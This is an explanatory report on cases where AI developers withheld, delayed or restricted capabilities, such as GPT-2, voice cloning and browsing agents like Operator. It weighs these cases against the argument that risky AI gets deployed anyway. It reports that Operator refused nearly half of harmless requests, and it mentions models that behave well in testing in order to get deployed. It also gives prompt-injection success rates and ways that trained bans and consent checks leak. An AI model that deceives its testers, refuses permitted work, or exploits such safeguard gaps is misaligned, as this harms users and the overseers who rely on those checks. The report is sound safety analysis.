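# Agent capabilities that AI developers delayed, restricted or withheld over safety concerns

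## What counts as holding a capability back, and what would it show?

AI developers sometimes withhold a finished capability, delay it, or release only part of it because they think it could do serious harm. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release publicly. Anthropic judged the model too good at attacking software for a broad release and gave access only to chosen partners, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers.

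Cases like this bear on an old argument about catastrophic risk from AI. Many versions of the argument include a step where somebody uses a dangerous system despite the danger, because it is useful and a rival is close behind. Developers who hold such a system back appear to be evidence against that step. The strength of that evidence depends on the exact claim in the step and on details of each case that are often hard to find out.

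### The deployment premise

The most careful statement of the step comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He has in mind systems that beat the best humans at work that brings power (science, strategy, hacking), that make and carry out plans, and that plan with an accurate picture of what gaining power over people would bring about. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it, and deployment comes into three of them:

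- There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. He gives this 80%.
- It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but which are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". He gives this 40%.
- Some of the deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power, with total damage above a trillion dollars. He gives this 65%.

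The three probabilities multiply to about 21%, assuming anyone can build such systems. He put the probability of the whole argument, ending in existential catastrophe, at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. These steps rely on a claim this report calls the deployment premise, which is that people will use AI systems despite their dangerous flaws because the systems are attractive to deploy.

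Carlsmith acknowledges that people mostly don't use things that don't work. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, he writes, we would expect people not to fly. A house-cleaning robot that kills cats will not sell. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost around $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. So he does not expect companies to knowingly ship systems that are already visibly misbehaving. He worries about systems that do well in testing but have flaws it misses, either because nobody can test every situation in advance or because the system behaves well in order to get deployed.

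Several pressures favour releasing such a system. The developer takes the profit while much of the possible harm falls on other people, as with carbon emissions. A rival can get ahead while the developer spends time on safety. And as more groups learn to build these systems, it becomes more likely that one of them is reckless or wrong about its own product. Carlsmith compares the situation to a laboratory of engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design a vaccine or help win a senate race in return for food and entertainment, so somebody eventually puts them to work. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS writes that where the law leaves release to a company's discretion, shareholders and fierce competition may make it difficult to hold back.

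Competition doesn't inevitably lead to a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies compete hard without one, as Carlsmith notes, possibly because regulation and liability keep safety standards from falling. Humanity has also refrained from cloning humans, and countries like the US cut back on nuclear power after a few accidents, perhaps more than they should have.

### What counterevidence would have to look like

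The premise includes the word "some", so it is true even if nine developers hold a system back and a tenth releases it.

Suppose ten developers can each build a given system, each has a 90% chance of holding it back, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each developer's chance were 99%, the chance that all ten hold back would still be only about 90%. Real developers do not decide independently, since a bad accident could make them all more careful and a reckless launch could make them all less so. But the calculation shows why restraint by a single company, even a very careful one, does not refute the premise.

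To be strong evidence against Carlsmith's account, a case would have to pass a demanding test: people badly wanted the system, a reasonable tester could have missed its flaw or judged it acceptable, and the restraint either covered everyone able to release the system or lasted until someone fixed the flaw. Holding back a visibly broken product doesn't qualify, however sensible it may be, because Carlsmith predicts that developers will do this.

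Weaker cases are still some evidence. The 65% above is partly a guess about how companies and governments will respond to temptation and early warnings, and that guess should change slightly whenever a developer gives up significant revenue because of a real danger.

### Kinds of restraint, and some vocabulary

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decisions as determining whether, how and under what conditions a developer releases a system. A developer *withholds* a capability when it has finished building it but gives no general access and sets no release date. It *delays* when it releases later than planned, and *restricts* when it releases the system but blocks certain tasks, sites, tools or users. A *limited preview* is early access for a small or paying group, which the developer presents as a test before wider release. *Trusted access* gives vetted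 users access that the general public does not get. One episode can fit several of these terms. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and ran a trusted-access scheme for its partners.

It is unclear whether releasing a system with added safeguards counts as holding a capability back. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen what goes in and out), monitoring use, and making an agent ask its user before it acts. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how, after OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, the industry gave up on withholding models and settled on testing them, adding safeguards and releasing them. If that counts as restraint, so does nearly every major launch, and the term becomes too broad to be useful. It seems better to count safeguards only where they took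 away something users wanted, or where the developer delayed the launch to add them.

Many of the recent cases concern agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only answers. An agent that reads web pages or email is open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the text and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because their developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download and can't take them back, so developers can hold a capability back only before release.

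Developers explain their decisions mainly in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy that ties levels of capability to the safeguards the developer must have in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt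 development until it has specified them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a model without comparable protection. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

OpenAI also said in April 2025 that even its most advanced models up to then could not pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. If that is right, OpenAI's earlier decisions to hold capabilities back show how it acts when the dangers are fairly small.

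### Six questions for each case

What did the developer hold back, from whom, and for how long? What did the developer lose by doing so? Which hazard did it have in mind, and what ended the restriction?

Developers seldom withhold a capability from everyone. Carlsmith treats deployment as the point where a system leaves the test environment and gains real-world influence. By that definition, a company that keeps a model from customers but uses it on its own code has deployed it, which is usually called internal deployment. The length of a delay means little without knowing what the developer had to fix. Six months is a long time to add a confirmation button but may be very short for a flaw nobody knows how to fix.

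If a developer loses little by holding a capability back, we learn little about what it would do with more at stake. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has written about "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that cause the sender to lose something if it fails to follow through. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, or sink costs at the start, for instance in testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs that fall due later, such as continuing verification. It can also pay reducible costs up front and earn them back over time, for instance by investing in models whose workings people can interpret. Holding back a finished model so that it earns nothing looks most like a sunk cost, because the developer can't recover the revenue lost in those months. Offering a limited preview to paying customers may cost the developer almost nothing.

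How much a developer gives up by holding a capability back also depends on its position in the race. Carlsmith's 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written in his own name after he joined Anthropic, distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A company burns a lead by slowing down while it is comfortably ahead, and drops out by slowing down when it knows it will fall behind. He is writing about the pace of development, but the distinction also applies to release. Only a company that accepts falling behind has clearly resisted the competitive pressure in the deployment premise.

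How a restriction ended is often the most informative detail. If the developer released the capability because it had built safeguards that dealt with the danger, the restriction worked as intended. If it released the capability because a rival had shipped something similar, competition led to the release, only later than it might have otherwise. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, the case shows how the developer treats imagined dangers, which is useful but less informative. The public eventually got a model of the Mythos class, Claude Fable 5, and Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172* that it came with strong safeguards.

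### Why the hazard matters

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the routes to harm partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend ("knowingly" in a loose sense that includes learned instincts). In a mistake, the system does harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed maintenance. The paper also includes structural risks, which arise among many actors with no single one at fault. Hijacking by outsiders deserves a separate category, because in a prompt injection the bad intent comes from a third party rather than the user or the agent.

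An agent's mistakes and hijackings usually hurt the customer. An agent that sends its user's money to a stranger because a web page contained the instruction is a bad product, and even a company unconcerned about catastrophe would hesitate to sell it.

When a capability is misused, the customer gets what they want and someone else is harmed, so a developer that turns the customer away gives up business to protect outsiders. The deployment premise assumes that companies won't do this, so holding a capability back over misuse is real evidence against that part of the premise.

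Withholding a capability to prevent misuse is much weaker evidence of how a developer would handle a misaligned system. The potential for misuse is comparatively easy to demonstrate, because testers can ask a model to break into a program and see whether it succeeds. A misaligned model that passes its tests gives decision-makers no such clear evidence, and Carlsmith expects more capable systems to give fewer warning signs whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem. The safeguards also differ. OpenAI lists trust-based access among its safeguards against malicious users. For misaligned models, it lists measures such as overseeing the model's actions and limiting what the model can reach, because vetting customers doesn't help when the danger comes from the model itself. A company can be very strict about misuse and still give the same model to favoured clients and its own engineers.

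The two hazards overlap. A model that can hack for a criminal might also hack on its own initiative, and OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model it rates High in cybersecurity capability.

### Motives, and the cases nobody hears about

The counterfactual test is whether the developer would have acted the same way without the safety concern. Many cases will be hard to score on it, because companies also hold products back when they aren't ready, cost too much to run or raise legal worries. Talk of danger is also good advertising, though the same announcement can reflect justified caution. The Decoder quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who called "too dangerous to release" a great way to build buzz but added that he expected the caution over Mythos Preview was warranted.

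Safety is a more plausible explanation for holding a capability back if the developer withheld only the hazardous part and released the rest, or if it set a written condition for release beforehand and kept to it. Safety is a less plausible explanation if the delay coincided with a shortage of computing power. A developer can also sincerely hold a capability back for safety and have no effect, so its motive and the effect of its restraint need to be assessed separately. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) doubts that Mythos Preview was unique, since the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published findings with smaller, cheaper, public models.

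Known cases may be an incomplete record, because outsiders often depend on companies to disclose what they held back. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. By the time it published that post in March 2023, Anthropic had begun releasing Claude, explaining that publicly available systems were no longer so far behind. Without Anthropic's account, outsiders would have had little evidence of the delay. Other companies may have held back models without disclosing it.

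Without a timely account of a developer's tests, it is just as hard for an outsider to tell whether the developer found a problem and released the model anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI shipped GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and that Google published the equivalent document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after launch. These facts do not show that either model was dangerous. Fortune also suggested that Anthropic's openness about the strange behaviour of its Claude Opus 4 model could make other companies less forthcoming, for fear of the same backlash.

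The public record probably overstates how often developers hold back, because a company can get credit for announcing restraint but gets none for quietly shipping despite doubts. Companies also hold back without announcing it, which makes the record understate restraint by an unknown amount. The known cases can't show how common restraint is without a total to compare them with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that European rules now require companies to give their reasons for proceeding with a deployment, which should make some of these decisions more visible, at least to regulators. The requirement doesn't cover models that companies shelve, because those are never deployed.

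## What did holding back text generators and voice cloning achieve before agents?

The best-known early case of an AI developer holding back a finished model is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. Developers held back voice cloning a few years later. Neither was an agent, and in both cases the developers worried mainly about misuse.

### GPT-2's nine months

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and by repeating that step it could continue any opening a user supplied, often for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

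The model was fairly crude. Even on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first, to give the field time to talk. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

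In May OpenAI settled on a "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released the third version on August 20 with its six-month follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019). Synced (2019) reported that the full model came out on November 5. Parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, are a rough measure of its size. The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found each model's text.

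| Release | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

(OpenAI's earlier figures for the three smaller models were 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Before releasing the larger GPT-2 models to the public, OpenAI gave them to outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes their work. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and got it to write propaganda for those positions. This showed that misuse was possible, but by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but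 no code, instructions or actual cases.

Machine-written text turned out to be difficult to detect. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will catch 95 of them. It will also flag 495 of the 9,900 human-written posts, so about five in six of its alarms will be false. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be false. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%.

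### Who else could build it

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a full-size model, though some groups were able to. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar system called Grover and withheld its large versions. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, decided not to release a large GPT-2. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own generator. Nvidia had trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times GPT-2's size.

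Several organisations were therefore copying OpenAI's restraint, with no law requiring it. This part of the episode matters most for the deployment premise, because it shows that one company's decision can spread to others able to build the same thing. The restraint didn't last long. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its own schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

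### Was the danger overestimated?

OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were probably overstated. By November 2019, larger models had been public for up to a couple of months, with no visible flood of fake text. The Decoder reported that Chip Huyen, an AI researcher then at Nvidia, thought the staged release wasn't especially useful because others could easily replicate the work.

The evidence of safety was weaker than it looks, however. The full model wasn't public for most of those months, so the lack of known misuse was better evidence about the smaller versions. OpenAI also couldn't monitor people who downloaded a model and ran it on their own computers. Its own research showed that generated text was hard to detect, so a quiet spam campaign could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of all threats.

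OpenAI also became more willing to release the full model because the Cornell scores rated its text only marginally more credible than that of the version already public, 6.91 against 6.72. This comparison is a sensible way to judge a single step, but a developer that relied on it for a series of small steps could end up releasing something it would have refused to release all at once.

Defenders of the delay mostly argued that it set an example. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed. Huyen also thought the delay might be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

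The precedent had little direct influence for some years. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which returned to withholding with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The delay also produced research: the surveys, the propaganda experiment, a detector and a template contract for sharing unreleased models. These were useful, but none made GPT-2 itself harder to misuse. The model OpenAI published in November had no new built-in safeguard, and anyone could keep a copy permanently.

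The nine-month delay also cost OpenAI no sales of GPT-2, since it eventually gave the model away for free. The delay gave some protection against a danger that nobody could measure well in February, so it seems defensible even if the danger was small. But it is almost useless as evidence of what a company does when a lot of money is at stake.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI had more to sell when it held back voice cloning. Its Voice Engine, which it first developed in late 2022, uses a 15-second recording of a person speaking to read text aloud in their voice. The model doesn't need retraining for each speaker. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the result resembles how the speaker would have said the words.

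OpenAI put Voice Engine into products well before most people had heard of it. In September 2023 it used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies, and in November it began offering developers six preset voices, each made from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. OpenAI described this history in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). It restricted only the ability to add new voices.

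OpenAI had planned to open up that ability too, first to about 100 "trusted developers" on March 7, 2024, and then more widely, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*, which retells a TechCrunch report based on a draft announcement. OpenAI had set prices of $15 and $30 per million characters, depending on quality, and BGR reported that it had also trademarked the product. It then postponed the launch at the last moment.

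On March 29, OpenAI instead published *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), an announcement with no way to sign up. It cited the risk of misuse, which it said was especially pressing in an election year. A small group of partners kept their access, including HeyGen, which used the tool to translate videos while preserving the speaker's voice, and doctors at a Rhode Island health system, who restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had recorded for a school project. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they couldn't let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

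OpenAI also said that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. These safeguards provided a rough standard for judging an eventual release, although OpenAI made no promise about when, or whether, that would happen.

TechCrunch reported a year later that the tool was still in limited preview (*A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool*, 2025). The election can't explain the whole delay, since it was over by November 2024. In the same month as TechCrunch's report, Neowin quoted OpenAI as saying it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices. By December 2025, OpenAI was advertising "broader access" to what it now calls Custom Voices, which run on newer speech models. Salama (2025) wrote in *Updates for developers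 building with voice* that, for safety, OpenAI still limited them to eligible customers, who had to go through its sales staff.

That was about 21 months after the cancelled launch, and the restriction has never fully ended. OpenAI's current developer guide still limits cloning to customers the company approves. The speaker must record a fixed sentence giving consent, and the voice in that recording must match the sample. An organisation can make at most 20 custom voices. The consent recording addresses the first of OpenAI's 2024 conditions fairly directly, but the guide doesn't mention a no-go list. OpenAI extended custom voices to its newest voice model in September 2026, when it published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

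### Why a voice is cheaper to hold back than text

A text generator's useful and dangerous capabilities are nearly the same. A model that can write a good business email can also write a good phishing email, and OpenAI had no way to remove only the second skill from GPT-2. One more fake article also does little damage by itself, and the fear in 2019 was that models would produce them in large numbers.

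Criminals can use a cloned voice to harm a particular person immediately. They can phone someone's parents in that person's voice and ask for money, or get into a bank account protected by voice recognition. Because of the risk to bank accounts, OpenAI recommended that banks phase out voice recognition for account access. The person whose voice is copied is also a victim, and usually hasn't consented to the copying.

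But most customers don't need a specific person's voice. They want a blog post read aloud or a support line that sounds pleasant, and a preset voice does this about as well. A developer can therefore remove voice cloning, which enables identity theft, and still sell most of the product. OpenAI did this again in 2024 when it restricted the spoken output of GPT-4o, a model that handles sound directly, to preset voices. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried cloning and impersonation on OpenAI's newer voice models and found that the models already followed OpenAI's policy by default.

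OpenAI has since found another way to reduce what customers lose from its limits on voice cloning. They can now describe a voice in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent, and get a new voice that isn't copied from a recording. OpenAI offers this to all its API customers (developers who build on its models) and doesn't require a consent recording, though it forbids requests to imitate a named person. A company that wants a distinctive brand voice may no longer need cloning.

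The people who lose out are those who want a particular person's voice, like the patient in Rhode Island or someone who wants to hear a translated film in the actor's real voice. OpenAI served a few of them through its partners. It gave up some revenue from the rest, and the published prices suggest it had expected some, but it gave up much less than "OpenAI withheld its voice model" implies.

### Microsoft's research model and Microsoft's product

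Microsoft's VALL-E models clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* reported that VALL-E 2 had reached human parity, meaning that on two standard collections of recordings its speech scored at least as well as the real speakers' on accuracy, naturalness and similarity. *VALL-E Family* also said the company had "no plans" to put the model into a product or widen access. It listed fooling voice identification systems and impersonating a specific speaker as possible misuses, and said any real-world use should include a way for speakers to approve the use of their voices.

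Microsoft may well have kept the VALL-E research model in the laboratory, but it released voice cloning through its cloud business, which makes this a less clear case of withholding. The cloud business had announced a public preview of a cloning service called Personal Voice on November 15, 2023, according to Liao (2024) in *Azure AI Speech launches new zero-shot TTS models for Personal Voice*. It made the service generally available on May 21, 2024, according to Li (2025) in *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech*. Microsoft described VALL-E as one of several research approaches in the field and never stated that the product ran on it.

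Microsoft limited Personal Voice to eligible customers with approved uses and required a spoken statement from the person whose voice they wanted, according to *What is personal voice (preview) for text to speech?* Microsoft also added watermarks. OpenAI later adopted very similar safeguards, which makes its long delay harder to explain. Microsoft was already using consent recordings when OpenAI cancelled its launch, so OpenAI can't have been waiting for them to be invented. Perhaps OpenAI doubted that it could enforce such rules on a large scale, or perhaps cloning wasn't a priority.

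Microsoft now sells voice cloning more openly. Its *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) advertises voice copies made from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, available to customers who apply. In tests across 11 languages, 45.5% of listeners preferred the generated speech, 44% preferred the real recordings, and the rest were undecided. Microsoft now promotes speech that listeners can hardly tell from a real person's, although that quality had seemed to be a reason for keeping VALL-E 2 in the laboratory.

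Meta also kept its Voicebox speech model from the public in 2023, citing the risk of misuse. Digital Trends grouped it with VALL-E 2 and with products from Google and the start-up ElevenLabs as systems with similar aims. Like VALL-E 2, Voicebox was a research model, so Meta wasn't cancelling a product that was ready for sale.

Microsoft has also tried the opposite policy with VibeVoice-TTS, a model that can generate 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. It published the model for anyone to download on August 25, 2025. Eleven days later it removed the code, explaining in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool in ways it did not intend. The removal could do little because other people had already copied the larger version. One re-uploaded copy remains on Hugging Face and includes Microsoft's notes on responsible use.

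### What people could buy anyway

According to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024), start-ups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI announced that it would hold back its own tool, and somebody had recently used a fake of President Biden's voice in robocalls. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* named ElevenLabs and Respeecher among OpenAI's rivals. American regulators had reacted faster than most developers, making AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024.

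More voice cloning tools are now available. Google's *Voice replication* explains how to copy a speaker's voice with Gemini models. xAI lets users make up to 30 custom voices for free on its website, but only customers on its enterprise plan can automate the process.

Voice fraud happened even though OpenAI stayed out of this market. BGR described phone scams that used cloned voices of victims' relatives, as well as fakes of celebrities, all made without ChatGPT. Its writer still thought OpenAI was right to wait, because adding voice cloning to a popular, easy-to-use product would make abuse easier. That is plausible, since many people who would never look for a specialist tool might try a button in an app they already use. But nobody knows how much fraud the delay prevented, and determined scammers had other options throughout.

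Most of the protection now depends on consent checks, which vary in strictness. The voice company Speechify used to accept a name and an email address as proof that a speaker had agreed. *Voice cloning consent* describes the company's move to a system where the speaker reads out a phrase Speechify supplies, and the company compares the recording with the voice the customer wants to clone. Speechify has not yet switched off the last connections that skip this step.

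*Voice Cloning with Consent*, a guide to designing these checks, recommends that speakers record a sentence they have never said before, directly through a microphone so that nobody can submit an edited file. OpenAI's scheme is looser because it publishes its consent sentences and has customers upload the recordings as files. Even the stricter design is "not foolproof", because a person could generate the sentence with a different cloning tool. Microsoft's claim that its system makes unlicensed cloning impossible therefore seems too strong.

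The loophole is a limited problem because anyone who can fake the consent recording already has a working copy of the victim's voice and gains only a better one by passing the check. The checks are more useful against people who have no other cloning tool, and the number of such people depends on how strict the least careful available service is.

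## Which tasks were browsing agents forbidden, and were the bans lifted?

OpenAI could leave voice cloning out of its speech products and still sell most of what customers wanted. It took a similar approach to browsing agents, which operate websites for a user by clicking buttons and filling in forms. An agent that can order groceries can also move money out of a bank account, so in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to allow the first task and forbid the second. By late 2026 they had dropped many of these limits, in some cases after publishing evidence that the agents had become safer.

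The developers worried mainly about mistakes and prompt injection, which usually hurt the customer, so task bans are fairly weak evidence against the deployment premise. However, the bans are unusually well measured because both companies published how often their safeguards failed.

### How OpenAI set the rules for Operator

Operator, which OpenAI released to a small group of users in January 2025, worked from screenshots and used a cursor and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company decided what to forbid by first distinguishing tasks, which are what the user wants done, from actions, which are the steps the agent takes to do them. Buying shoes is a task, while searching for them, going to the checkout and paying are actions. OpenAI then graded tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. Ordering the wrong shoes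 does little harm, so Operator could buy shoes but had to ask before paying. OpenAI banned buying and selling stocks because it considered this too risky even with a confirmation.

The company ran the agent without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday jobs, such as shopping and managing email, and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: the agent sent an email to the wrong person, twice wrongly removed email labels in bulk, ordered the wrong food, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. Most of these were only annoying, but the medication error could have injured someone.

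OpenAI enforced its policy with several safeguards:

- It trained the model to refuse the riskiest tasks, such as banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. In a test on artificial examples, the model refused 94% of the tasks it should have.
- It stopped the agent from opening websites that could enable activities OpenAI prohibits.
- It trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for it.
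- On sensitive sites such as email services it required "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
- It added a separate monitor that examined the screen and paused the agent when it detected a likely prompt injection.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the reduction was the same for the five serious errors, the agent would still make about one in every 200 tasks.

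Prompt injection was harder to fix. OpenAI assembled 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Without safeguards, 62% of them worked on the model, and 23% still worked on the final version. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught. The monitor missed one of 77 further attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

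### What the bans cost, and how they leak

Caution made Operator less useful. OpenAI acknowledged that it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious. On a standard ChatGPT test, Operator refused nearly half of the harmless requests, scoring 55% at avoiding needless refusals, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The test was designed for a chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many errands Operator refused.

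In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a stronger model called o3, which reduced needless refusals, but kept the ban on banking. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that needless refusals on its agent tests fell from 30% to 13%, while refusals of illicit activities and prohibited financial tasks rose from 97% to 100%.

A ban that depends on training only makes refusal likely. A model that refuses 94% of forbidden tasks will attempt the other 6%. It will usually ask for confirmation before finishing, but Operator failed to ask 8% of the time. If the two failures were independent, about one forbidden task in 200 would go ahead without a refusal or a request for confirmation. They probably aren't independent, because a request strange enough to get past one rule may also get past the other. Confirmation also does little when the user wants the forbidden task done, because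 they will approve it.

Site blocks work outside the model, so a clever prompt can't bypass them, but they cover only the sites that somebody thought to list.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. A successful prompt injection could do more damage than with Operator because the agent had more tools and access to more private data.

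OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes new limits on the agent. The company turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers couldn't extract what it remembered about the user. It also limited the terminal to GET requests, which normally fetch data, and allowed those only for images, certain datasets and related information. OpenAI said it might revisit both limits. The agent also had to refuse to gamble, buy regulated goods, dig up private information about people or transfer money between accounts. OpenAI separately switched on safeguards against biological misuse. At launch, an OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the agent would refuse high-risk tasks like banking for now.

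OpenAI compared the new agent with both versions of Operator. The figures are success rates, so higher is better.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
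| Resists attacks that steal data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists attacks that make it fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The first row shows that a trained ban can weaken from one model to the next while the written rule stays the same. ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of these tasks, compared with 2% for the o3 version of Operator, and OpenAI did not explain the difference. In OpenAI's tests, however, the new agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. A failure to refuse was therefore much more likely to lead to a confirmation request, and perhaps a transfer the user had asked for, than to a theft without the user's knowledge.

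The last row is more worrying because an attacker can steal a user's data without the user's approval. ChatGPT agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than the o3 version at resisting attacks that directed it to look for private data. These tests left out OpenAI's monitors and other safeguards, so the product was safer than the table suggests, but OpenAI didn't publish how much safer.

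### Atlas and what replaced it

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent could use sites where the user was already signed in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other programs or files on the user's computer. It paused on certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching.

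In July, OpenAI turned memory off for ChatGPT agent, but it relaxed that limit in Atlas. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that the Atlas agent could use stored memories of sites the user had visited, if the user had enabled them. OpenAI said it had done thousands of hours of testing against attacks, but it published no figures with the Atlas launch to show that giving an agent memory had become safer since July.

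The limits on code, downloads and extensions stayed in place until OpenAI retired Atlas on August 9, 2026, and moved agentic browsing into ChatGPT. OpenAI still listed them in the middle of that year. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser less than a year after launch* (2026) called the move a reshuffle, made while OpenAI was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic. OpenAI doesn't seem to have retired the browser for safety reasons.

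The browser that replaced Atlas can do more. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* advertised downloads and account logins as improvements, but gave no test results to explain why an agent could now handle downloads safely. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* confirms that ChatGPT itself can download files there. The new browser also supports extensions, though that doesn't necessarily mean the agent can install them.

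A second replacement, ChatGPT Work, took over from ChatGPT agent in July 2026 and started out much stricter. It had a "cloud browser" that ran on a remote computer, and the first version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* limited it to public pages. The browser couldn't accept passwords, sign in or complete a payment, and the task stopped if a site required any of those steps. These limits were tighter than any OpenAI had imposed on Operator, which could buy things from the start.

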